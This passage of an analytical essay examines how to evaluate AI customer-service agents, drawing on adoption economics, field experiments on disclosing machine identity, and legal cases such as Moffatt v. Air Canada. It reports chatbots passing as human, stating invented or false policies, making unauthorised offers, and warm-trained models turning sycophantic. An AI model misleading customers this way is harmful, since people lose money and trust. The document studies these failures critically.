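One could reasonably reply that the argument about definitions overlooks the best evidence, which is that companies keep paying for these systems. A developer loses little if a benchmark score is wrong, whereas a bank that deploys a bad agent has to deal with angry customers, repeat calls and lost business. The bank's managers also have information that no outsider has. Klarna has used its assistant for more than two and a half years and has given it harder work despite embarrassing publicity. In November 2026 it opened a waiting list for a second assistant, which shops and buys things for customers, according to Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026). A company would be unlikely to do this if its first assistant hardly worked.

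I find this persuasive up to a point. Continued use is much better evidence than an announcement, because the company has had time to notice any problems. It is strong evidence that the assistant handles many simple enquiries at a price that suits Klarna. But companies also adopt things that merely cut costs. Almost every large company adopted keypad menus, which isn't proof that the menus serve callers as well as a person would.

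An invented example shows where the two views part. Suppose a human agent costs $6 per enquiry and solves 80% of problems, while a service agent costs $1 and solves 50%. If each unsolved problem costs the company X dollars in repeat calls and lost business, then the two options cost:

human agent: 6 + 0.2X  service agent: 1 + 0.5X

The service agent is cheaper whenever X is below $16.67, so the company should adopt it if an unsolved problem costs the company $10, even if the customer loses $100 in fees and an afternoon. Adoption therefore shows that the agent is good enough given the company's own losses. How much it shows about customers' losses depends on how easily customers can leave. A shopper can try another shoe shop next time, but someone with a disputed Klarna debt can't take the dispute to another lender.

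Customers also don't seem to be asking for AI customer service. Communications of the ACM cites a 2024 Gartner survey in which 64% of customers said they would prefer companies not to use it, mainly because they worried about difficulty reaching a person. Some of them may have had older chatbots in mind and might feel differently after using a good agent. Still, a company's decision to adopt AI doesn't show that its customers prefer it, because they never had a choice.

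Companies may also adopt AI assistants, or at least announce them, for reasons unrelated to service. Klarna was preparing to go public for much of this period, and Fintech Takes notes that it built a large part of its pitch to investors around using AI to cut costs. That doesn't make the figures false, but it helps explain why the company publicised how many agents the assistant replaced rather than how many problems it solved.

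Adoption bears more directly on whether a system is worth deploying, mainly from the company's point of view, than on the other three claims a test might support. It would be better evidence of whether customers' tasks get completed if companies bore more of the consequences of failure, or if customers could always choose to deal with a person, a choice that some laws now protect.

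## Sales and collection calls: what changes when customers know

In May 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), the woman at the salon gave no sign of knowing she wasn't talking to a person. The NZ Herald reported that the person who answered one of the recorded calls addressed Duplex as "sir". Duplex hesitated like a person, telling the salon, "Umm, I'm looking for something around May 3rd" (Quartz, 2018).

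The hesitations had a practical use. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that an "uh" signals to the listener that the system is still working on its answer. But Duplex also sometimes waited longer than necessary before answering a complicated sentence, because this made the conversation feel more natural, even though it didn't help make the booking.

Duplex could handle only a few narrow tasks. Leviathan and Matias wrote that it completed most of them alone and signalled to a human operator when it couldn't, but they gave no success rate. A success rate would have been hard to interpret because it would have partly measured how well Duplex passed for a person. A busy restaurant might hang up on a machine but take the same booking from a human caller.

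Critics worried that Duplex could be misused, for example to make spam calls to businesses, and that it could deceive the people who answered. Google promised to "be transparent about where and when Duplex is being used", though The Week noted it didn't specify how. Within days, Google said the system would identify itself.

### What an announcement cost in sales

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans*, measured how sales change when a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. A financial services company called more than 6,200 customers to offer a loan renewal. Customers were randomly assigned to a human worker or a chatbot, and whether and when the chatbot made the disclosure was also random. The calls followed a tight script, and customers decided quickly.

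When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as the company's proficient workers and four times as well as its inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call what it was, its purchase rate fell by about 80%, leaving it no better than the inexperienced workers.

A simple identity separates the two things that a comparison between an undisclosed machine and a person measures. Let H be the success rate of human workers, U that of the undisclosed machine, and D that of the same machine when customers know what it is. Then

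U − H = (D − H) + (U − D)

D − H compares the machine with people when customers know which they are talking to, and U − D is what the company gains by not telling them. With proficient workers as the standard, the identity is 0 = −80 + 80. Customers' ignorance made up for the chatbot's large disadvantage, so a company that measured only U and H would wrongly conclude that its chatbot was as good as its best workers.

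A commercial test can therefore contain an unannounced imitation game. This game is easier for the machine than the Turing test because the customer has not been warned that they may be talking to a machine. Language models with a persona prompt have passed even the Turing test.

The 80% may overstate the effect of the mistaken belief alone. On an unsolicited sales call, "I am a chatbot" also suggests that the company is dialling thousands of people, which is a reason to stop listening however capable the chatbot is. Luo and colleagues found that informed customers were curt and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its knowledge hadn't changed. The negative effect of disclosure was smaller for customers who had used AI before, and when the disclosure came late in the call.

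The effect of disclosure also seems smaller when the person called has more to gain. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran an experiment with 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%, while humanlike touches such as interjections raised it. A driver looking for a load has a reason to stay on the line with a machine. But responding to a call is easier than taking out a loan, so the contrast with Luo and colleagues' result is only suggestive.

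### Debt collectors with an obviously synthetic voice

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese online lender that used software to telephone borrowers who had missed a payment. The borrowers didn't need to be told they were talking to a machine, because its synthetic voice was "easily recognized as not human". The software, which wasn't a language model, sorted each borrower's response into one of seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time, and chose a scripted reply.

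The lender left almost all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) to the software permanently, but gave larger ones to human callers within six days. Someone who owes 299 yuan is much like someone who owes 301, so comparing debts just below and just above 300 yuan shows the effect of the caller. After a month, the software had collected about 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than people had, with later payments discounted. After a year, it was still 5 points behind. Human callers also telephoned two to four times as often in the first few weeks, so some of this gap reflects the extra calls.

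The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Human callers handled half of them throughout. The software handled the other half for the first four days of calls, and then people took over.

| Days since the payment was due | How far the group that began with software was behind |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |

The remaining 0.8-point gap hardly shrank over the next 11 months. Borrowers first contacted by the software were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments.

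It is hard to say how much of this came from borrowers knowing that the caller was a machine, because the experiment had no undisclosed version. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the software within ten seconds than on a person. But on the first call they answered, 21 percentage points fewer promised to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine doesn't feel binding. That is plausible, and it would be a real disadvantage of being known as a machine. But the software was also poor at conversation and ended 22% of its calls because of a long silence, so the experiment measures D − H for a limited machine.

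By contrast, in another pair of field experiments on loan collection, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, undisclosed AI agents collected 49–94% more than human workers when the AI displayed an emotion that suited the situation. This fits the idea that disclosure makes AI agents less effective, but these agents were also probably better at displaying emotion than the lender's scripted software.

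All these calls serve the company first. A machine that persuades people to pay or borrow is useful to a lender, but it hasn't completed any request those people made.

### Job interviews with a declared machine

Job interviews provide the best evidence that a machine can do well without hiding that it is a machine. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. The company's voice agent, built on a language model, told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human recruiter would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could adapt its questions to applicants' answers.

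The company randomly split 67,056 eligible applications into three groups. The voice agent was to interview 40,103 applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the rest could choose between the two. Of the applicants assigned to the agent, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Those assigned to the agent were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Most recruiters (61%) had expected the agent's interviews to be worse than their own.

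Recruiters knew which interviews the agent had conducted, so they might have been more generous to those applicants. If they had lowered the standard, the additional recruits should have been worse, but among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the agent were 6% more likely to be in the job a month after starting. In the 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel also report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attribute the agent's success to asking for the relevant information more consistently than a large team of recruiters did.

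Disclosure probably still lowered the agent's offer rate. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI. If they would otherwise have been as likely as everyone else to get an offer, the rate would have been 9.73 / 0.95, or 10.2%. That is about half a percentage point higher, compared with the agent's overall advantage of one point. This estimate is rough, because some of those who left would have recognised the machine and left even without an announcement, and others may have stayed but said less. The experiment had no undisclosed group, so it couldn't measure the true effect.

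When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI, whereas most customers in Gartner's survey didn't want AI in customer service. The procedure may have raised the share who chose the AI. If an applicant didn't choose in time, the voice agent called to explain how it worked and ask for a decision, and someone who wants a job soon might well agree to an interview with the agent already on the line.

A machine that has identified itself as one can't owe its good results to passing as human. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment is therefore much better evidence of usefulness than a sales record from an undisclosed chatbot, although a person still made every hiring decision. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cautions that the experiment covers a single provider, labour market and type of job. An interview also mostly involves collecting information, and the agent didn't have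 to decide whether an applicant deserved an exception to a rule.

### Alibaba's customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 field experiment that comes closer to ordinary customer service. It took place on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. A service agent based on a language model handled standardised enquiries for 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it and could step in. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves.

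For the kinds of enquiry the agent was allowed to handle, chats became about 15% shorter, but customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When analysed by the hour instead of the day, the rise was 2.5 percentage points and statistically significant.

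About a third of these chats never reached a person. Wang and colleagues matched them with similar chats handled entirely by people. The agent's chats took about 48% less time. (The paper gives 64.6%, but that is a difference in logarithms.) Customers were no more likely to return, but they rated the agent 0.86 points lower. Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower ratings were due to how the agent communicated, not how well it solved customers' problems.

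That conclusion is a little too generous to the agent. Chats that no worker had to take over were probably easier than they looked at the start, so the agent should have had fewer returning customers than the human workers, not the same number. In a sample transcript from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for an order and got only 598 back. The agent replied that the refund had gone through without a problem. The customer, whose annoyance had little to do with the agent's manner, kept asking where the money was. A worker then took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and returned the rest.

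The experiment didn't vary disclosure, so it can't show how much of the low ratings came from customers realising they were talking to a machine. Wang and colleagues mention that failed attempts could raise doubts about "the identity or competence of the service provider". Some customers may have been judging whether they were talking to a human, as in the Turing test, while asking for a refund.

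Customer satisfaction depended heavily on when the AI agent handed over to a person. When it passed on an enquiry because it was too difficult, customers were as satisfied as if a person had handled it throughout. When it did so only after software had detected frustration, ratings were 0.93 points lower and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to return. The workers also put less effort into these chats.

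### Telling customers, and letting them leave

Companies in the European Union can no longer freely choose whether to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission summarises it as a duty to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one directly. Fadilpašić (2026) points out in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?* that postponing penalties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems didn't affect this duty. Feleppa (2026) reports in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza* that companies that breach it risk fines of up to €15 million.

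The duty applies regardless of the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding. The Commission approved their content on 20 July, with formal adoption to follow once the translations were ready. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the duty covers chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents, but not simple automation such as rule-based quick answers. Another firm, Covington, explains that customers must receive the notice no later than their first interaction with the system. This rules out the late disclosure that reduced the penalty in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

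The law doesn't require disclosure when it is obvious from the circumstances that one is dealing with an AI, so the duty to disclose is clearer when the imitation is more convincing. The lender's synthetic voice might qualify for this exception, but Duplex plainly wouldn't.

California's law is older and narrower. Since 2019, it has prohibited using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. The law covers websites and apps, so telephone calls like those Luo and colleagues studied would probably fall outside it. Many ordinary service chats probably would too, because an agent that changes a delivery address isn't selling anything.

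Other rules concern customers' access to a human agent. A Spanish law passed in December 2025 entitles customers of large companies and basic services, such as electricity, to speak to a person when they ask. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require companies to disclose the use of AI at the start of a call and, on request, transfer customers to a human agent in the United States.

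A high containment rate is better evidence about the service agent when customers can reach a person just by asking than when their only way out is to hang up. But if customers can leave this easily, those who stay are unrepresentative, and a careless comparison can favour the wrong side.

Leaving out customers who refuse to talk to an AI agent can make its results look better than they are. Suppose a company assigns 1,000 customers to an AI agent and another 1,000 to human staff, who solve 700 of their customers' problems. In the agent's group, 200 customers with difficult problems immediately ask for a person, and 80 of them get their problems solved. The agent solves 600 of the other 800 problems, a success rate of 75%, compared with 70% for the staff. But across everyone assigned to the agent, only 680 problems are solved, or 68%. Jabarian and Henkel avoided this mistake by counting every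 applicant assigned to the voice agent, including those who refused to talk to it.

### Prejudice in the score

Telling customers that they are talking to an AI removes one distortion from a test of usefulness but may introduce another. If customers hang up or stop cooperating as soon as they learn this, a competent agent will get a low score for reasons unrelated to its competence. Luo and colleagues interpreted their result this way, as prejudice against a machine that was objectively good at its job.

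This objection is serious for an engineer who wants to know whether an agent can complete tasks, because a customer who hangs up after five seconds provides no information about whether the agent would have found the order. It is much weaker for a company deciding whether to deploy the agent. The company's customers will have the same prejudice next month, and in the EU it can't avoid the problem by not telling them that the agent is an AI.

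Customers can also be reluctant for good reasons rather than out of prejudice. Someone who has wasted ten minutes with a bad chatbot has evidence about chatbots, and the Taobao customer who was owed money had reason to be wary of the agent. Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty among customers with experience of AI, which suggests that attitudes can improve, though that will depend on what the experience was like.

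An experiment could separate the label from the ability by varying both. In this invented example, the figures are the percentage of requests completed:

| | Customers believe it is a person | Customers believe it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A person answers | 80% | 70% |
| A machine answers | 78% | 66% |

A company that truthfully tells customers whether a human or a machine is calling would compare 80% for the human with 66% for the machine. The company should care about this 14-point gap, but most of it comes from what customers believe. When customers are told the same thing about both callers, the machine is only 2 to 4 points behind, and this is the difference an engineer should care about.

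In two of the four groups in this experiment, customers must be lied to, either by being told that a machine is a person or that a person is a machine. The EU now prohibits the first lie. A more practical approach is to tell all customers when they are dealing with a machine, grade the outcome by the company's records instead of by ratings, and report separately how many customers refused to deal with the machine and how many it failed.

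## Air Canada's chatbot and the cost of a convincing wrong answer

Customers can know they are talking to a machine and still believe what it tells them. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced bereavement fares to people travelling because a close relative has died, and Moffatt asked its chatbot about them.

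The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced fare afterwards by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. In the same reply, the words "bereavement fares" linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38. The next day, Moffatt applied for the reduced fare, and Air Canada refused. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and mostly won (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024).

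### What the tribunal decided

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To succeed, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The quoted words are his, and the airline's own argument was broader, since it would also have freed the airline from liability for anything its telephone staff told customers.

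Rivers held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to trust. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

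The order binds only Moffatt and Air Canada. Moffatt could enforce it through the Provincial Court, but no court has to decide the next case the same way. In another case, a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal described even the tribunal's own earlier decisions as "not binding", though persuasive. National Magazine's *Bad chatbot* says that rules on companies' liability for AI "probably won't be written in small claims court".

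The decision also leaves open whether a careful company would be liable. Rivers found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care, but he had no evidence about how it built or tested the chatbot. A company that had tested its chatbot on every fare rule could argue that a rare remaining error wasn't due to negligence.

### Three ways to grade the chat

A Turing-test judge who saw only the chatbot's reply would have little reason to think a machine wrote it. The reply is polite and to the point, and an employee who misremembered the policy could have written the same thing. Even a judge who knew the policy might take the mistake as a sign that a person wrote the reply.

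The chat would probably also have counted towards a good containment rate. Nothing in the decision suggests that the chatbot passed Moffatt to a human agent, and Moffatt then bought a ticket. Moffatt telephoned the airline that day to ask how big the discount would be, but many companies would count this as a separate enquiry. A stricter company might have checked whether the customer came back within a week. It would have seen the refund application that the chatbot had told Moffatt to send, which arrived on the sixth day.

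The chatbot's mistake shows up only when someone compares the chat with Air Canada's policy, a check that takes less than a minute. The chatbot correctly changed no records, so τ-bench's database comparison would have found no fault.

### Errors that sound like correct answers

When people are unsure, they often hesitate, speak vaguely or offer to check with a colleague. A chatbot can state a false rule as smoothly as a true one, which deprives customers of these clues.

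Suppose a human agent answers 5% of questions wrongly, and sounds unsure in half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A customer who double-checks only the unsure answers will check 12% of all answers and catch half of the errors. If a chatbot is also wrong 5% of the time but always sounds certain, the same customer will check nothing. The chatbot therefore misleads twice as many customers, although it is just as accurate.

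Details can make a wrong answer more convincing. Air Canada's chatbot gave Moffatt a deadline, named a form and linked to an official page. These are normally signs that someone has looked up the rule, and a customer who doesn't know the rule has little else to judge the answer by.

Participants in the GPT-5.2 study often thought the agent had succeeded when the grading program marked a failure, which suggests that customers miss many errors. But the study didn't vary how confident the agent sounded, so it doesn't show how much the agent's wording contributed. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same false answer, adding "I'm not certain" for only one of them, and counting how many people in each group opened the linked policy.

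### Warmer models made more mistakes

Companies understandably want a service agent to be kind to someone whose grandmother has just died, but training a language model to sound kinder can make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher first reported this in July 2025 in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. Nature published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, in April 2026.

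The three Oxford researchers took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, they tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the model and the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat and asks whether it is. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

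Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone doesn't explain the warm models' higher error rates. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge, and all five did on mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could easily have missed the problem.

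A bereaved customer who asks "I can claim this back later, can't I?" is sad and may also hold a false belief. But the 7.4-point figure can't be applied directly to service agents. The models are old, and the questions tested what they knew, whereas a service agent is usually given the company's policy. Companies also often set an agent's tone through instructions rather than training, and when Ibrahim and colleagues did this, the effect was smaller and less consistent. There is also no evidence that Air Canada had made its chatbot warmer. Still, a company that changes its agent's tone should retest the agent on company policy.

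### From an invented login rule to a car offer

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that switching between devices logged them out. When one user asked customer support why, "Sam" replied by email that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", according to eWeek. Sam was a bot, and the rule didn't exist. Goldman (2025) recounts in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users reported cancelling their subscriptions, and that a co-founder apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

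The invented rule was convincing because it explained what users were seeing. It was also harder to check than Air Canada's mistake. Moffatt could have found the real rule by following a link, but Cursor's website was unlikely to have a page saying that a rule didn't exist. A policy check therefore has to flag statements that the policy doesn't support, as well as those that contradict it. Sam's answer could also have hidden the bug, since customers who believe a fault is intentional have no reason to report it.

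A German case from 2026 went further than Moffatt's. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had said its two well-known doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They weren't, and the clinic's website had never said they were. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it using only correct information, and that customers know AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles.

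The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected all of this in May. After the association complained, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which the judges took as proof that it controlled the chatbot. They saw no evidence that customers routinely check such answers. They thought many consumers trust a computer's answer more because machines seem less prone to error than people, though this was their own view, not an experimental result. The court prohibited the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

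No similar case seems to have been decided in the United States as of June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). But California passed a law in 2025 that bars companies in civil cases from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, would now fail there too.

Chatbots also make offers, and a mistaken one can cost much more than a wrong answer about a fare. In 2026, Quinn, a chatbot used by a BMW dealership in Toronto, offered Zack Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for his car. The chatbot had confused the amount he still owed on his loan with the price the dealership would pay, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026). He accepted, not knowing that Quinn was an AI. An employee noticed the mistake, and the dealership cut the offer to C$20,000. It honoured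 the original figure only after CBC News got involved, the Miami Herald reported. No court had to rule on the difference between the two offers, which was 11 times Moffatt's damages.

Customers can't necessarily hold a company to everything its chatbot says. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law journal post, describes a shop whose chatbot issued a code for an 80% discount that it had no authority to give. The shop cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. A customer in that position would find it harder than Moffatt did to show that relying on the chatbot was reasonable. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is responsible when a customer's leading question prompts a false answer.

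### Five thousand customers in a million

A service agent that avoids false statements about policy in 99.5% of its conversations still misinforms 5,000 customers a month if it has a million conversations in that time.

The error would barely change the company's averages. Even if all 5,000 customers noticed it immediately and gave the agent one star instead of five, its average rating would fall by only 0.02 stars. Most wouldn't notice until they tried to use the rule, long after they had answered the survey.

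The errors may also be concentrated, as they were among the callers in the τ-Voice example. For instance, the agent might be wrong every time about one rule that 0.5% of customers ask about. Moffatt's chatbot may have failed in this way. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the chat took place before ChatGPT's release, so it could have been repeating a badly written script.

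Reading random conversations is a slow way to find such an error. A manager who reads 200 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no false statement. It works much better to ask the agent about every rule in the policy several times, in different words. One question about applying after travel might have exposed Air Canada's mistake. The Hamm judges similarly thought that a cosmetic clinic should have expected questions about its doctors' qualifications.

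### Weighing the errors against the savings

Suppose the agent also saves the company C$5 per conversation, or C$5 million a month. If each misinformed customer loses as much as Moffatt's award, their losses come to C$3.25 million. The savings are larger, so the agent looks worthwhile if we compare only these totals.

But customers bear most of those losses. Moffatt spent 15 months getting the money back. If one misinformed customer in 50 also recovered their money, the company would pay about C$65,000 in damages and the other 4,900 customers would lose C$3.19 million. Rulings like Moffatt's give companies more reason to prevent errors, but the effect is small if few customers sue.

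Human agents make mistakes too, so an AI agent's error rate should be compared with theirs, not with perfection. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) similarly argues that companies should be legally responsible for their AI agents as they are for people who act on their behalf. Replacing human agents with this service agent would misinform 5,000 fewer customers a month if the humans misstate the policy in 1% of conversations, but 4,000 more if they do so in 0.1%.

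Even careful people make mistakes in writing. The tribunal's decision lists every fare, charge and tax, and Moffatt should have received C$670.88 based on those figures. Rivers made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour, and one of them replaced a total that Moffatt had calculated correctly.

Random assignment, as suggested for Klarna, would let a company measure both rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 0.5% and 1%, it would need about 4,700 conversations in each group.

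The error rates alone wouldn't be enough for a comparison, because some errors cost far more than others. If human agents give the wrong opening hours in 1% of conversations and each mistake costs the customer C$10, the average loss is 10 cents per conversation. If the service agent misstates a refund rule in 0.5% of conversations and each mistake costs C$650, the average loss is C$3.25, more than 30 times as much even though it makes half as many errors.

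A customer who gets a wrong answer from a human agent may call back and reach another who knows the rule, whereas a chatbot with a faulty script will repeat the mistake to everyone. But once someone notices the error, the company can correct the script for all customers at once, as Aesthetify did with its filter. Retraining hundreds of people takes longer and works less reliably.

A company can send some enquiries to human agents and leave the rest to the service agent. Suppose all 5,000 false statements come from 20,000 conversations about refunds and fare rules, and human agents would get only 5% of those conversations wrong. Passing all 20,000 to human agents would cost the company an extra C$100,000 a month, but it would cut the number of misinformed customers from 5,000 to 1,000 and save customers about C$2.6 million. The service agent would still handle 98% of conversations.
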